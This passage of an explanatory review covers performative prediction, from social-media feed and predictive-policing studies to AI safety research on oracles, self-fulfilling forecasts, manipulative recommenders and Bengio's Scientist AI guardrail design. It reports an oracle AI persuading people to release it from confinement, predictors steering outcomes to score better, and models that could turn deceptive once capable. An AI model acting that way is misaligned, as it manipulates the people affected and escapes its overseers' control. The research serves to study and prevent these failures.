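*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X itself used. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of the users had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

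Turning the algorithm on made users' opinions more conservative. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on these opinions, even though that comparison involved three times as many people and could have detected a reverse shift of the same size. Neither switch measurably affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

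| Experiment | Users | Length of change | Main result for attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological feed | About 44,000 | 3 months | No detectable change |
| X: hostile posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party |
| X: hostile posts added | 529 | 1 week | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party |
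| X: algorithm turned on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X: algorithm turned off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant change |

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer by news organisations. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that if these users went back to the chronological feed, they would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore keeps many of the sources it introduced. Another possible reason for the difference is that people who had chosen the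 chronological feed were unlike other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The shift in opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. They didn't test what happens when people start using it. Taking the algorithm away had no detectable effect on attitudes on either Meta's platforms or X, which helps to reconcile the two sets of results.

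The disagreement over hostility is harder to resolve. Piccardi and colleagues changed it within a week, while the Meta researchers and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect over much longer periods. This is probably partly because the interventions changed people's feeds by different amounts. Nyhan and colleagues' intervention removed only 1.24 uncivil posts per day from the average user's feed, because only about 3% of posts on Facebook were uncivil. Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day (the median was 22) down each X user's feed, and its users saw a lot of political posts. A ranking aimed directly at hostile posts can apparently change how people feel about their opponents, at least until the next day, when the researchers measured it. Whether the platforms' ordinary rankings make people more hostile remains unclear.

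### What experiments on single users leave out

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals but not those of their friends. A user with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that such experiments are therefore unsuitable for measuring effects on a whole society.

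An experiment on scattered users could greatly understate the effect of changing everyone's feed. Suppose that a change to one person's feed reduces that person's hostility by 0.02 standard deviations, and that people also move by 0.8 of the average change among their friends. The experiment would measure a reduction of 0.02. If the platform changed everyone's feed, hostility would fall by 0.02/(1 − 0.8), or 0.1 standard deviations, which is five times as much. People's changes would reinforce each other, as the two cautious rivals' arms purchases did in Richardson's model. Nobody knows the real value of the 0.8, and an experiment on scattered users can't measure it.

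Short experiments can also miss long-term effects, because removing something for a few weeks may not undo what it did over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Short experiments can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial might make smoking look healthy.

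The Meta researchers acknowledged that their design could not measure "general equilibrium" effects, meaning the effects of changing the feed for everyone. Munger quotes this caveat in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* and asks what else the studies can tell us. The studies reliably show how a ranking changes what people see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept those results and object only to using them to draw conclusions about society. They recommend assigning whole groups of friends to the same feed, and combining experiments with observational data and models of how behaviour spreads.

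Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation is probably 10 or 20 times larger than these experiments would measure, because they changed each feed only slightly and briefly. Multiplying 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a substantial part of the national rise. But he doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries adopted the same platforms without becoming more polarised. This evidence has weaknesses too, since people who never go online can still pick up hostility from relatives and television, but it is at least evidence about whole societies.

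### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. The officers then find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes go into the records that the software uses next.

Suppose two districts, Ashby and Brook, have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in Ashby and 40 in Brook because they used to patrol Ashby more. Each week the department sends out 100 patrols, divided in proportion to the records, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. The table compares the expected records after a year with those the department would expect if it split its patrols evenly.

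| | Recorded in Ashby | Recorded in Brook | Ashby's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After a year, patrols follow the records | 372 | 248 | 60% |
| After a year, patrols split evenly | 320 | 300 | 52% |

When patrols follow the records, the gap in recorded crimes between the districts grows from 20 to 124. All the recorded crimes really happened, and the department has six times as much data as before, but it is no closer to learning that the districts are the same. If the department splits patrols evenly, the effect of the old bias fades.

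*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler et al., 2017) models this process as draws from an urn. Red and black balls stand for the crimes recorded in two districts. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends its officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of two identical districts will end up with at least three quarters of the patrols.

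If the crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where a department that allocated patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to the second district. But this takes a very long time. If the two districts start with equal and fairly large numbers of records, the first district's records have to grow about 58-fold before the second gets even 60% of the patrols. Over the few years that a department might use such software, old biases and early luck would matter more than a one-point difference in crime.

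Real software can settle on one district faster than the urn does. PredPol, which Los Angeles and other American cities adopted, gives recent crimes more weight and recommends the areas with the highest predictions, instead of dividing patrols in proportion to the predictions. If a department sends every patrol to whichever district has the most recorded crimes, and counts only the crimes its patrols find, a lead of one crime is enough to keep all patrols there permanently.

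Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people can call the police from places without patrols. If two districts have equal crime and residents report it equally often, their reports eventually restore an even split. When crime rates differ, the reports don't fully correct the imbalance. If the rates are 10% and 20%, the safer district should get a third of the patrols. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 27% if the software gives equal weight to reported crimes and crimes that officers discover, and only 9% if reports have a tenth of the weight. Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the discovered crimes before they reach the software, so that a district does not build up records merely because more officers went there.

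The evidence for the feedback loop consists of mathematics and simulations. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol for drug crime in Oakland, California. They found that the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods and that its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use. The loop should be much stronger for drug offences, most of which police discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report.

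### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin

Police patrols act on a prediction by going where the software sends them. A prediction may change very little when the people who receive it have to work out what to do about it. Wisconsin's public schools use a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each pupil's chance of graduating on time several years in advance. It labels some pupils as high risk, in the hope that schools will give them extra help.

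*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's records. The system ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores were just above or just below the cut-off for a riskier label. These pupils are nearly identical on average, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably come from the label. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

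An earlier warning or a better model might not have helped much. Perdomo and colleagues found that a pupil's chance of graduating depended heavily on their school and district, and argued that the state could target help just as efficiently by choosing schools instead of individual pupils. A risk score adds little if a teacher in a poor district already knows that many pupils in the class are at risk but has no money for tutors.

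The system's high accuracy doesn't show that it helped, either. As with the hospital's readmission forecasts, warnings that worked would have looked too pessimistic.

### Gaming a score and improving

Residents of Ashby and Brook did not change their behaviour when the software sent more patrols, but people often do when they know how a system scores them. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. The 2016 paper *Strategic Classification*, by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, introduced the term and gave an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home helps to predict how well a child will do at school. If schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody would open, and the number would stop predicting anything.

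The paper treats this as a game with two moves. An institution first publishes its rule. A person with features x then chooses new features x′ to maximise

(value of the decision at x′) − (cost of changing from x to x′).

An institution that expects people to game its rule can set the rule to allow for it. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true credit score is at least 600. A loan is worth slightly more than £500 to each applicant, and applicants can raise their scores for £10 a point without becoming any more likely to repay. If the lender sets the cut-off at 600, applicants with true scores from 550 to 599 will pay to reach it. If the lender sets it at 650, only people with true scores of at least 600 will reach it, so the lender gets exactly the borrowers it wanted.

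This costs good borrowers money. Someone with a true score of 600 now has to spend £500 on tricks to get a loan they deserved anyway. If some people have to pay £20 per point, perhaps because they can't afford good advice, one with a true score of 620 would have to spend £600 and would give up. The lender's error rate wouldn't show what borrowers spent, and the lender might never hear from those who gave up.

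People can raise a score by improving, which changes something that affects the outcome, or by gaming it, which changes only something that used to correlate with the outcome. A borrower who pays off a debt raises their score and also becomes more likely to repay the next loan. A borrower who moves the same debt between several cards may raise their score just as much while remaining exactly as risky. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that designing a score to encourage improvement therefore requires knowledge of causes, which a model fitted to old records doesn't automatically provide.

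Borrowers tend to raise their credit scores in whichever way costs them least per point. If a point costs £10 through gaming and £20 through paying off debt, the lender can make paying off debt the cheaper option by cutting the weight on the gamed feature by more than half. The new score will fit past borrowers less well, because the feature did help predict who repaid before anyone manipulated it. The score that best fits past data can therefore be a poor one to publish if it makes gaming the cheaper option.

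Rankings also change what people write when they want an audience. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues (cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues) measured a 23% increase in incivility among American politicians on Twitter, which they attributed partly to the politicians learning that rude tweets got a better response. If a feed ranks posts by expected engagement, politicians who write what their readers respond to are also writing what the model tends to rank higher. An experiment that changes a few thousand users' feeds can't detect this effect, because politicians write the same tweets for those users as for everyone else.

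### When a change in values is illegitimate

Newspapers, teachers and friends all change what people care about, and few would call this wrong in general. In an online essay, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that a change in someone's values is illegitimate if the person cannot direct the process and correct its course, or if something seriously impedes their ability to do so. Legitimacy therefore depends on how the values changed, not on what they became. If a woman subscribes to an opera channel because she would like to learn to love opera, and she can cancel at any time, the change in her values is legitimate even if the channel's algorithm causes most of it.

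Ammann's example of an illegitimate change is an AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants. It will guess better if the user always wants burgers and fries, so an assistant that narrows the user's tastes will appear to improve at its job. This is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense. Ammann argues that companies with high performative power have a commercial reason to steer, because predictable customers are more profitable. People's values could become simpler and more uniform as a result, even if no one means harm. She cites studies that found that recommendation platforms favour popular items and reduce the variety of what people see.

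A comment below the essay disputes the claim about predictability. The commenter writes that most recommenders only choose the item a user is most likely to engage with now, and that clickbait that works today may make the same user harder to predict tomorrow. The commenter sees the loss of variety as a side effect and is more concerned about recommenders trained on long-term engagement, which can acquire an incentive to change their users. Ammann largely agreed and replied that the pressure comes from prediction combined with the economic setting in which companies use it. The objection does not undermine her definition of illegitimacy, because people can lose control of their values whether or not anyone intends it. Her forecast that values will become simpler is weaker, because it depends on what companies reward.

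The commenter's other main objection is that the problem would remain even if every company were benevolent, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate. "Able to correct the change" is too vague for a developer to program. The commenter suggests comparing people's values with those they would have had without the AI system, and using the second set to judge the system's actions. This would at least stop a system from leading people into states they would otherwise have rejected. As the commenter concedes, it could also block good changes, such as a love of opera that someone would never have discovered alone. The values people would have had without a recommender are also hard to calculate, and television advertising might have shaped them just as much.

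X's algorithm only partly passes Ammann's test. Users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment chose to follow conservative activists and could have unfollowed them. But people can only correct a change that they notice, and about 74% of participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though many of them had spent a week with an altered feed. Turning X's algorithm off did not change users' opinions either, although the option to do so seems to be the kind of control that Ammann asks for. These were opinions about current events, measured over a few weeks. A shift in them is much smaller than the lasting change in values that Ammann fears, which no feed experiment has yet run long enough to detect.

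## When a predictor gains an incentive to influence

A recommender trained on long-term engagement has an obvious incentive to change its users. A predictor rewarded for accuracy can have a less obvious incentive to influence outcomes, because publishing a forecast can change events so that they match it. Whether the predictor has this incentive depends mainly on how developers train it, score it and choose between versions of it.

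### The debate over oracle AI

AI safety researchers use the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined whether people could safely use a superintelligent AI by confining it to this role. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that such a system would still be dangerous because it could persuade people to release it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had played a confined AI in five informal experiments, and in three of them he persuaded the other participant to release him.

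Armstrong nevertheless thought that a safe oracle would be much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to share their values. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers questions accurately.

This agreement breaks down when more than one answer would be accurate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, gives the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy when it forecasts a rise and sell when it forecasts a fall, so either forecast comes true. Someone who owns shares and someone who has bet against them would want different forecasts, and accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

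Accuracy on past data also doesn't determine whether an oracle should allow for its own effect, because the training data contain no cases in which its forecast changed the outcome. One model might learn to predict what will happen once people have read its forecast, while another learns to predict what would happen without the forecast, and both would get the same score in training. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing that answer. They consider this the ideal but knew of no training method that would make it more likely.

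### How accuracy can favour a panic

Suppose a system forecasts the chance of a bank run, and that two forecasts would come true if published: a calm one of 15% and a panicked one of 98%. When an event has probability p and the forecast is also p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected score, where lower is better, is 0.1275 for the calm forecast and 0.0196 for the panicked one. A system that picks forecasts by expected score therefore picks the panicked one.

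The score rewards certainty, whether the certain outcome is good or bad. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 5% and 90% both came true. Their expected errors are 0.0475 and 0.09, so the same system would have chosen the 5% forecast and kept depositors calm. A regulator who relied on it would be safe only as long as the better outcome was also the more predictable one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions, as the extreme case, that a dead person is much more predictable than a live one. A forecaster would need enormous influence to act on that, but when two forecasts would both come true, a small difference in predictability is enough to determine which one it makes.

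Some accurate systems would choose differently. If forecasts of 30% and 80% would each be accurate if published, a system that maximises its expected score will publish 80%. A system that just reports its honest estimates has no basis for choosing between them, so something else has to decide, such as which one it considers first. Rubi and Johannes think training is somewhat more likely to produce the second kind of system, because it is simpler. Both kinds have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to work out which forecast to report.

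### Fixed records and live results

Training on fixed records does not reward a model for causing the panic. Suppose developers train on records from before the system existed, in which 15% of similar banks suffered runs. The table compares two models' expected squared errors on those records and after publication of their predictions.

| | Always forecasts 15% | Always forecasts 98% |
|---|---|---|
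| Error on the old records | 0.1275 | 0.816 |
| Error after publication | 0.1275 | 0.0196 |

The model that predicts panic does far worse on the records, because no forecast can change what those banks' depositors already did. But if a company publishes both models' forecasts for different banks and keeps the model with the lower error, it will keep the one that predicts panic, much as the company in the earlier example kept the click model that made users predictable.

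A little calculus shows what live selection adds. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of p² − 2pq + q. When q is fixed, raising p slightly changes the error at a rate of 2(p − q), which is zero for an honest forecast. When q moves by s points for each point of the forecast, the rate becomes

2(p − q) + (1 − 2p)s.

The second term rewards steering and is absent when training on fixed data. With both terms, the error is lowest where p − q = s(p − ½), unless the best forecast is 0 or 100%. In the earlier biased-coin example, where s was 0.2, this rule gives the best-scoring forecast of 83.3%.

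Developers rarely include the second term on purpose, but Hudson lists four other ways a predictor could come to seek influence:

- A model might search through possible answers and compare their expected scores.
- Some form of selection other than ordinary training might favour influential models, as when companies compete for customers.
- A model trained only on history might behave differently once it is in use and can tell that its forecasts matter.
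- Developers might build future models by some method other than the gradual adjustment of parameters used today.

### Whether fixed data are enough

Some AI safety researchers argue that a very capable predictor would learn to influence what it predicts, even if its developers trained it only on fixed data. Predicting well requires many internal decisions, such as which inputs to examine and which calculations to do first, and training shapes all of them to improve accuracy. Once the system is in use, it has new ways to be accurate, including making forecasts that change people's behaviour. They argue that a system general enough to use every other means of improving its accuracy would use these too, because training never gave it the opportunity and so never taught it not to.

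Critics reply that this assumes a fully formed schemer and doesn't explain how training would produce one. Training improves a model in small steps. A partly formed schemer would sometimes mistake training for real use and give up some accuracy to try to influence the world, even though its outputs during training have no effect there. Its error would rise, and the next adjustment would weaken whatever had caused the mistake. Critics also point out that fixed data can't rule out any behaviour that appears only after training. A model that forecasts well in training and then crashes, or shows a picture of a paperclip, would fit the data equally well, so we need some further reason to expect steering in particular.

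Defenders of the argument answer that a model could be harmless while it is too weak to understand its situation, and become deceptive only once it can avoid such mistakes. They concede that they have no formal proof of this. The critics have the better case for a model that only fits weather or loan records, because such a model has no evident use for planning. Their case is weaker for forecasters built on language models, which have learned from the writing of people who make plans. Many of these forecasters have also been trained further on the results of their own actions.

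Plans for using language models as predictors often simply assume that the model has no incentive to influence what it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as possible and never gives a worse answer now to make later questions easier. The paper acknowledges that a trained language model could instead be an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run. Its incentives would then depend on its exact goal. Rubi and Johannes note that a system that maximised its total accuracy would have an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would have an incentive to get people to stop asking.

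### Experiments with hidden incentives

The first experiments on this problem used small simulations. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, considers a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve if it learns what its users like, or if it changes who its users are or what interests them. The paper calls the incentive to make such changes "hidden" if the system does not act on it.

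Krueger and colleagues found that adding population-based training could reveal a hidden incentive. In this method, developers run many copies of a system and repeatedly replace the worst performers with copies of the best. In a simulated recommendation service, strong versions of the method improved performance partly by changing the users. Moving the systems between groups of users during training reduced the problem, because a system then no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

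*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, tested a way to remove such an incentive. One simulated recommender learned to maximise engagement, while another was also penalised for moving users' preferences away from what those preferences were at the start or would naturally have become. The table gives the value of each system's recommendations according to three sets of preferences.

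| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the recommender influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the first recommender ended up well satisfied, but its recommendations were worthless by the users' original standards. The penalty reduced the satisfaction measured at the time by about 30% and made the recommendations much better by the other two standards. A company that measured only current satisfaction would choose the recommender that had changed its users more.

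These simulations show that the incentive can work as the theory predicts, but the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed. The later experiment on X found that a real feed changed which accounts people followed, but it did not test whether training had rewarded X's algorithm for doing so. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) see the same kind of incentive in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots.

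### Forecasting a world without the forecast

One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong proposed a way to train such a "counterfactual oracle". Developers hide a small, random share of the forecasts until the outcomes are known, and train the system only on those. A hidden forecast can't affect its own outcome, so training never rewards the system for influencing outcomes. Training this way is slow and requires many forecasts, because if developers hide one forecast in a hundred, the system learns nothing from the other 99.

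A system can also influence the outcome of a forecast it hides. Rubi and Johannes expect that people who badly want an answer will rephrase the question and ask again. If the system hides its first answer but publishes the second, the published answer can change the outcome that developers use to score the hidden one.

Other oracles cause a similar problem. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each system ignores the effect of its own forecast but has to account for the effect of the other's, which people will read. If the two systems keep adjusting to each other, they can settle only on a forecast that comes true once published, so they again have to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. Forecasting a world without the oracle doesn't solve this either, because people in that world would probably build another one. The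 system would have to forecast a world in which nobody could ever build or read an oracle, and those forecasts would be less useful because that world is so different from ours.

Specifying an imagined world to a language model is also hard. Hubinger and colleagues explain that users can give the model only observations, such as a news article, from which it infers what sort of world would have produced them. Given a report that a man has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, while a model with information that he grew up there may infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, a model given a report that nobody saw the central bank's forecast this month might infer that something terrible had happened to the bank.

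### Changing the scoring rule

Forecasting contests use proper scoring rules, such as squared error and the log score, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest beliefs. This is guaranteed only if forecasts do not affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but that most later work has left it unstated.

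Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that without this assumption, for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which exactly one forecast would come true but a different forecast gets a better expected score. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true exactly, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was on average about as wrong as one that puts one outcome's probability 7 percentage points too high and another's 7 points too low.

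For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Suppose an honest forecast of p receives an expected score of e^(kp), where k is a number the designer chooses. The best-scoring forecast misses the true probability by s/k, where s is again the forecast's influence on the outcome. If s is 0.5, keeping the error to one percentage point requires a k of 50. But with that k, a one-point mistake lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, so training with this rule would give a system little incentive to be accurate when the probability is near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

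The special rule also rewards some forecasts that come true more than others. It gives higher scores to high probabilities, so in the example it would favour the 98% panic over the 15% calm. A designer could reverse this by using e^(−kp) instead, but would first have to know that a high probability is the bad outcome. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits, but that result is also limited to two outcomes.

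Another approach keeps an ordinary scoring rule but treats the outcome probabilities as fixed whenever the system adjusts its forecast, as plain retraining does. Under suitable conditions, this leads to honest forecasts and gives the system no incentive to steer toward any particular one. Prediction markets can have a similar effect if each trader is too small to move the price much. But the starting point determines the result, as it did in the bank-run example.

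### Making predictors compete

A decision maker can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible action before choosing one. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through that choice, each one can be accurate without accounting for its own effect. But the predictor can still influence which action the decision maker chooses.

Hudson repeats an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010. A manager chooses between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. The predictor receives the log score of its forecast for whichever plan the manager chooses. If the predictor is honest, the manager picks A and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely says that A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks B and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56, because B's likely failure is easier to predict than A's 50/50 outcome.

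Hudson's solution uses two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. For each plan, the manager believes the more optimistic forecast. If one predictor forecasts 20% for plan A and the other accurately forecasts 50%, the manager picks A. The first predictor's expected score is −0.92 and the second's is −0.69, so the first loses by about 0.22. If both forecast 20%, both would get zero, and either could gain 0.22 by switching to 50%. Steering the manager towards a predictable plan no longer increases a predictor's reward, because the outcome becomes easier for the other predictor to forecast too.

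Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition gives the required incentive. Developers are therefore unlikely to create it by accident.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson rewarded an ordinary predictor for its accuracy on whichever action the decision maker chose. The predictor became very accurate about those actions, but its accuracy across all the actions fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competing predictors, both accuracy across all the actions and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and one version of it did so faster than training in which forecasts had no influence.

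The main theorems assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, and no one has yet shown that the method works outside toy settings. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. If the system predicts that the professor won't enjoy lunch at a certain restaurant, they might order something cheap there, which would make the prediction come true. The method is even harder to apply to a bank run, because thousands of depositors each decide for themselves instead of one manager choosing from a list.

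### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI project, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, tries to train a predictor that never acquires a preference about outcomes. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues describes a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. The system's training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it. The proposal deliberately left out equations, and the 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor supplies the formal argument.

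In this design, the predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from some starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. Software first labels most of the data as records of what somebody said. For example, if the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the software records only that the society made the claim, and the predictor separately estimates whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues intend this to stop the predictor from imitating the people in its data, including their goals. Another component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might account for the evidence, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.

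Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective, the adjustments to the model and the choice between saved versions depend only on the fixed data and the starting beliefs. Developers therefore can't choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts were after release. They can still train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own forecasts, as long as they never reward it for those effects.

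The formal definition requires symmetry. If two possible futures are mirror images under the starting beliefs, like the two results of a coin toss, swapping them must not change training. The paper illustrates this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts a chance of an upward step between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore push the number towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. A symmetrical predictor cannot do this, because if it forecasts 75% at +4, it has to forecast 25% at −4. But it could still hold the number near zero, since zero is its own mirror image. A calm bank and a failed one are probably not mirror images, so symmetry offers less protection there.

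The design handles self-fulfilling forecasts in a separate step. It treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, meaning an action whose effects the predictor can estimate like those of any other. An outer program, which the paper calls the scaffold, can then ask for the chance of a run if the system publishes 15%, or if it publishes 98%. It looks for forecasts that satisfy

q = the estimated chance of a run if the system publishes q.

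In the example, both 15% and 98% qualify. The outer program chooses between them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower estimated risk of a specified harm. If no forecast qualifies, the program can publish the one that comes closest to qualifying.

The outer program also uses the predictor as a guardrail. It compares the chance of harm if it publishes a forecast with the chance if it publishes nothing, an option that the distribution map in performative prediction lacks. The comparison is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the chance of a run would be 20% if the system published nothing. Publishing 15% reduces the risk, so the forecast passes. Publishing 98% raises the log-odds by about 5.3, so the guardrail blocks it. If the chance would be only 10% with no forecast, even publishing 15% would raise the log-odds by 0.46,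 and a cautious guardrail would block that too. This rule assumes that publishing nothing is the safer option, which is plainly wrong for a flood warning.

The outer program selects forecasts partly for their effects, so the system as a whole is somewhat agentic even if the predictor inside it is not. The advantage is that people can read and argue about the code that makes the selection, but they still have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI.

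Customers could also reintroduce selection by results, even if every vendor follows the training rules. If they buy from whichever vendor has the best record on live events, the market will favour predictors that make events more predictable. The design also allows developers to add the observed effects of past forecasts to the next run's training data. Repeated runs could then move outcomes as ordinary retraining does.

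### The safety bound

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit, even with the guardrail in place, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that at any point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Before training, when the models' parameters are still random, some share of the predictors at each level of error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share at any level. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

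The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so its value depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm, and that R should be small because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

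This illustration is weakest in assuming that the mistakes are independent, which was also the problem when many forecasters shared a model. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and according to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors could be more common if the harmful errors are of a kind that many models make. Nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar levels of error, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

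The safety case also assumes that the starting beliefs and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to produce a particular outcome. It assumes that the ideal posterior is itself safe when used with the guardrail, and that many forecasts that are acceptable one at a time do not add up to an unacceptable risk. The guarantee also depends on what the data reveal, because even a perfectly trained predictor will miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it.

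These arguments concern a design that nobody has yet built in full. The paper lists what the data-labelling software must do but doesn't provide the software. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the predictor from scratch.

Bengio and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, hostile queries designed to trick the system, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

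Many of the harms described in earlier sections fall within these exclusions. A thousand funds that each bought an honest volatility forecast could still sell at the same time. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies only to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a bank run may need only one published number. In that case, depositors' safety depends on the guardrail's estimate and on the criteria people wrote for the outer program.

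## How the risks compare with those of agentic systems

A published forecast can start a bank run, and so could AI agents that move their owners' savings between banks. Depositors might lose the same amount either way, but the runs would differ in how fast they spread, whether anyone could stop them and whom the depositors could sue. The table compares two clear cases, a score or forecast that people read and an AI system that pursues a goal with access to accounts, websites or markets.

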